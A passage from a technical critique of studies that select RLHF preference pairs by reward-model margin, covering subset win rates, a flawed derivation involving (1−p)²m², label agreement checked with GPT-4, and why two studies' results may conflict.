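The win rates for both kinds of subset are the best from several sizes, which biases the comparison with the full data in the subsets' favor. But the gains over the full data are 5 to 11 points, and the standard error for 512 test responses is about 2 points. The large-margin subsets also beat random subsets at nearly every size, so the result is probably real.

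The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs whichever subset they were trained on. Lin and colleagues report an improvement in "calibrated accuracy", but this is the average preference that a model predicts for the chosen response. Training on large margins can raise it by making the model more confident, without improving its rankings. The improvement in the language models is better evidence.

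The experiment doesn't show that consistency itself is useful. For Llama-2, selection lowered the variance of the margins from 1.13 to 0.93 but also raised their average from 1.28 to 1.89, so stronger preferences could explain the whole gain. To isolate the effect of diversity, the researchers would have to change the spread while holding the average margin fixed. Performance also fell when they kept less than about half the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

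Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It compares the ordinary loss, which treats every label as certain, with the loss expected if annotators judged the pair many times. For one pair, the squared difference between the two is

(1 − p)² × m²

where m is the margin and p is the probability that the chosen response would win again. The derivation averages the two factors separately and concludes that large, consistent values of p reduce the difference. But in this setup p is σ(m), so the factors depend on each other. The expression is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.072 at a margin of 1, 0.057 at 2 and 0.001 at 5. It is small for very large margins, as the researchers want, but it is smallest of all for a tie, because at a margin of 0 both possible labels give the same loss.

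Large margins seem to identify reliable labels. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs, it agreed with the original labels on 83% of pairs in the largest-margin fifth and on less than half in the smallest-margin fifth. Training on the smallest margins first produced reward models with accuracy below 50%. Yet Qi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and their small-margin selection reached 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a random selection of the same size.

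The results may conflict because the margins came from different kinds of models. Lin and colleagues used a reward model that had already been trained on the pairs it was sorting, so a small margin often meant that the label contradicted what the model had learned from the other pairs, or that the responses were nearly equal. Qi and colleagues used a separate, larger model than the one they were training, so a small margin may more often have meant a subtle but real difference. The two studies also used different tests. The margin alone can't show whether a pair is difficult or mislabelled, so a developer who adds difficult pairs has to check their labels.
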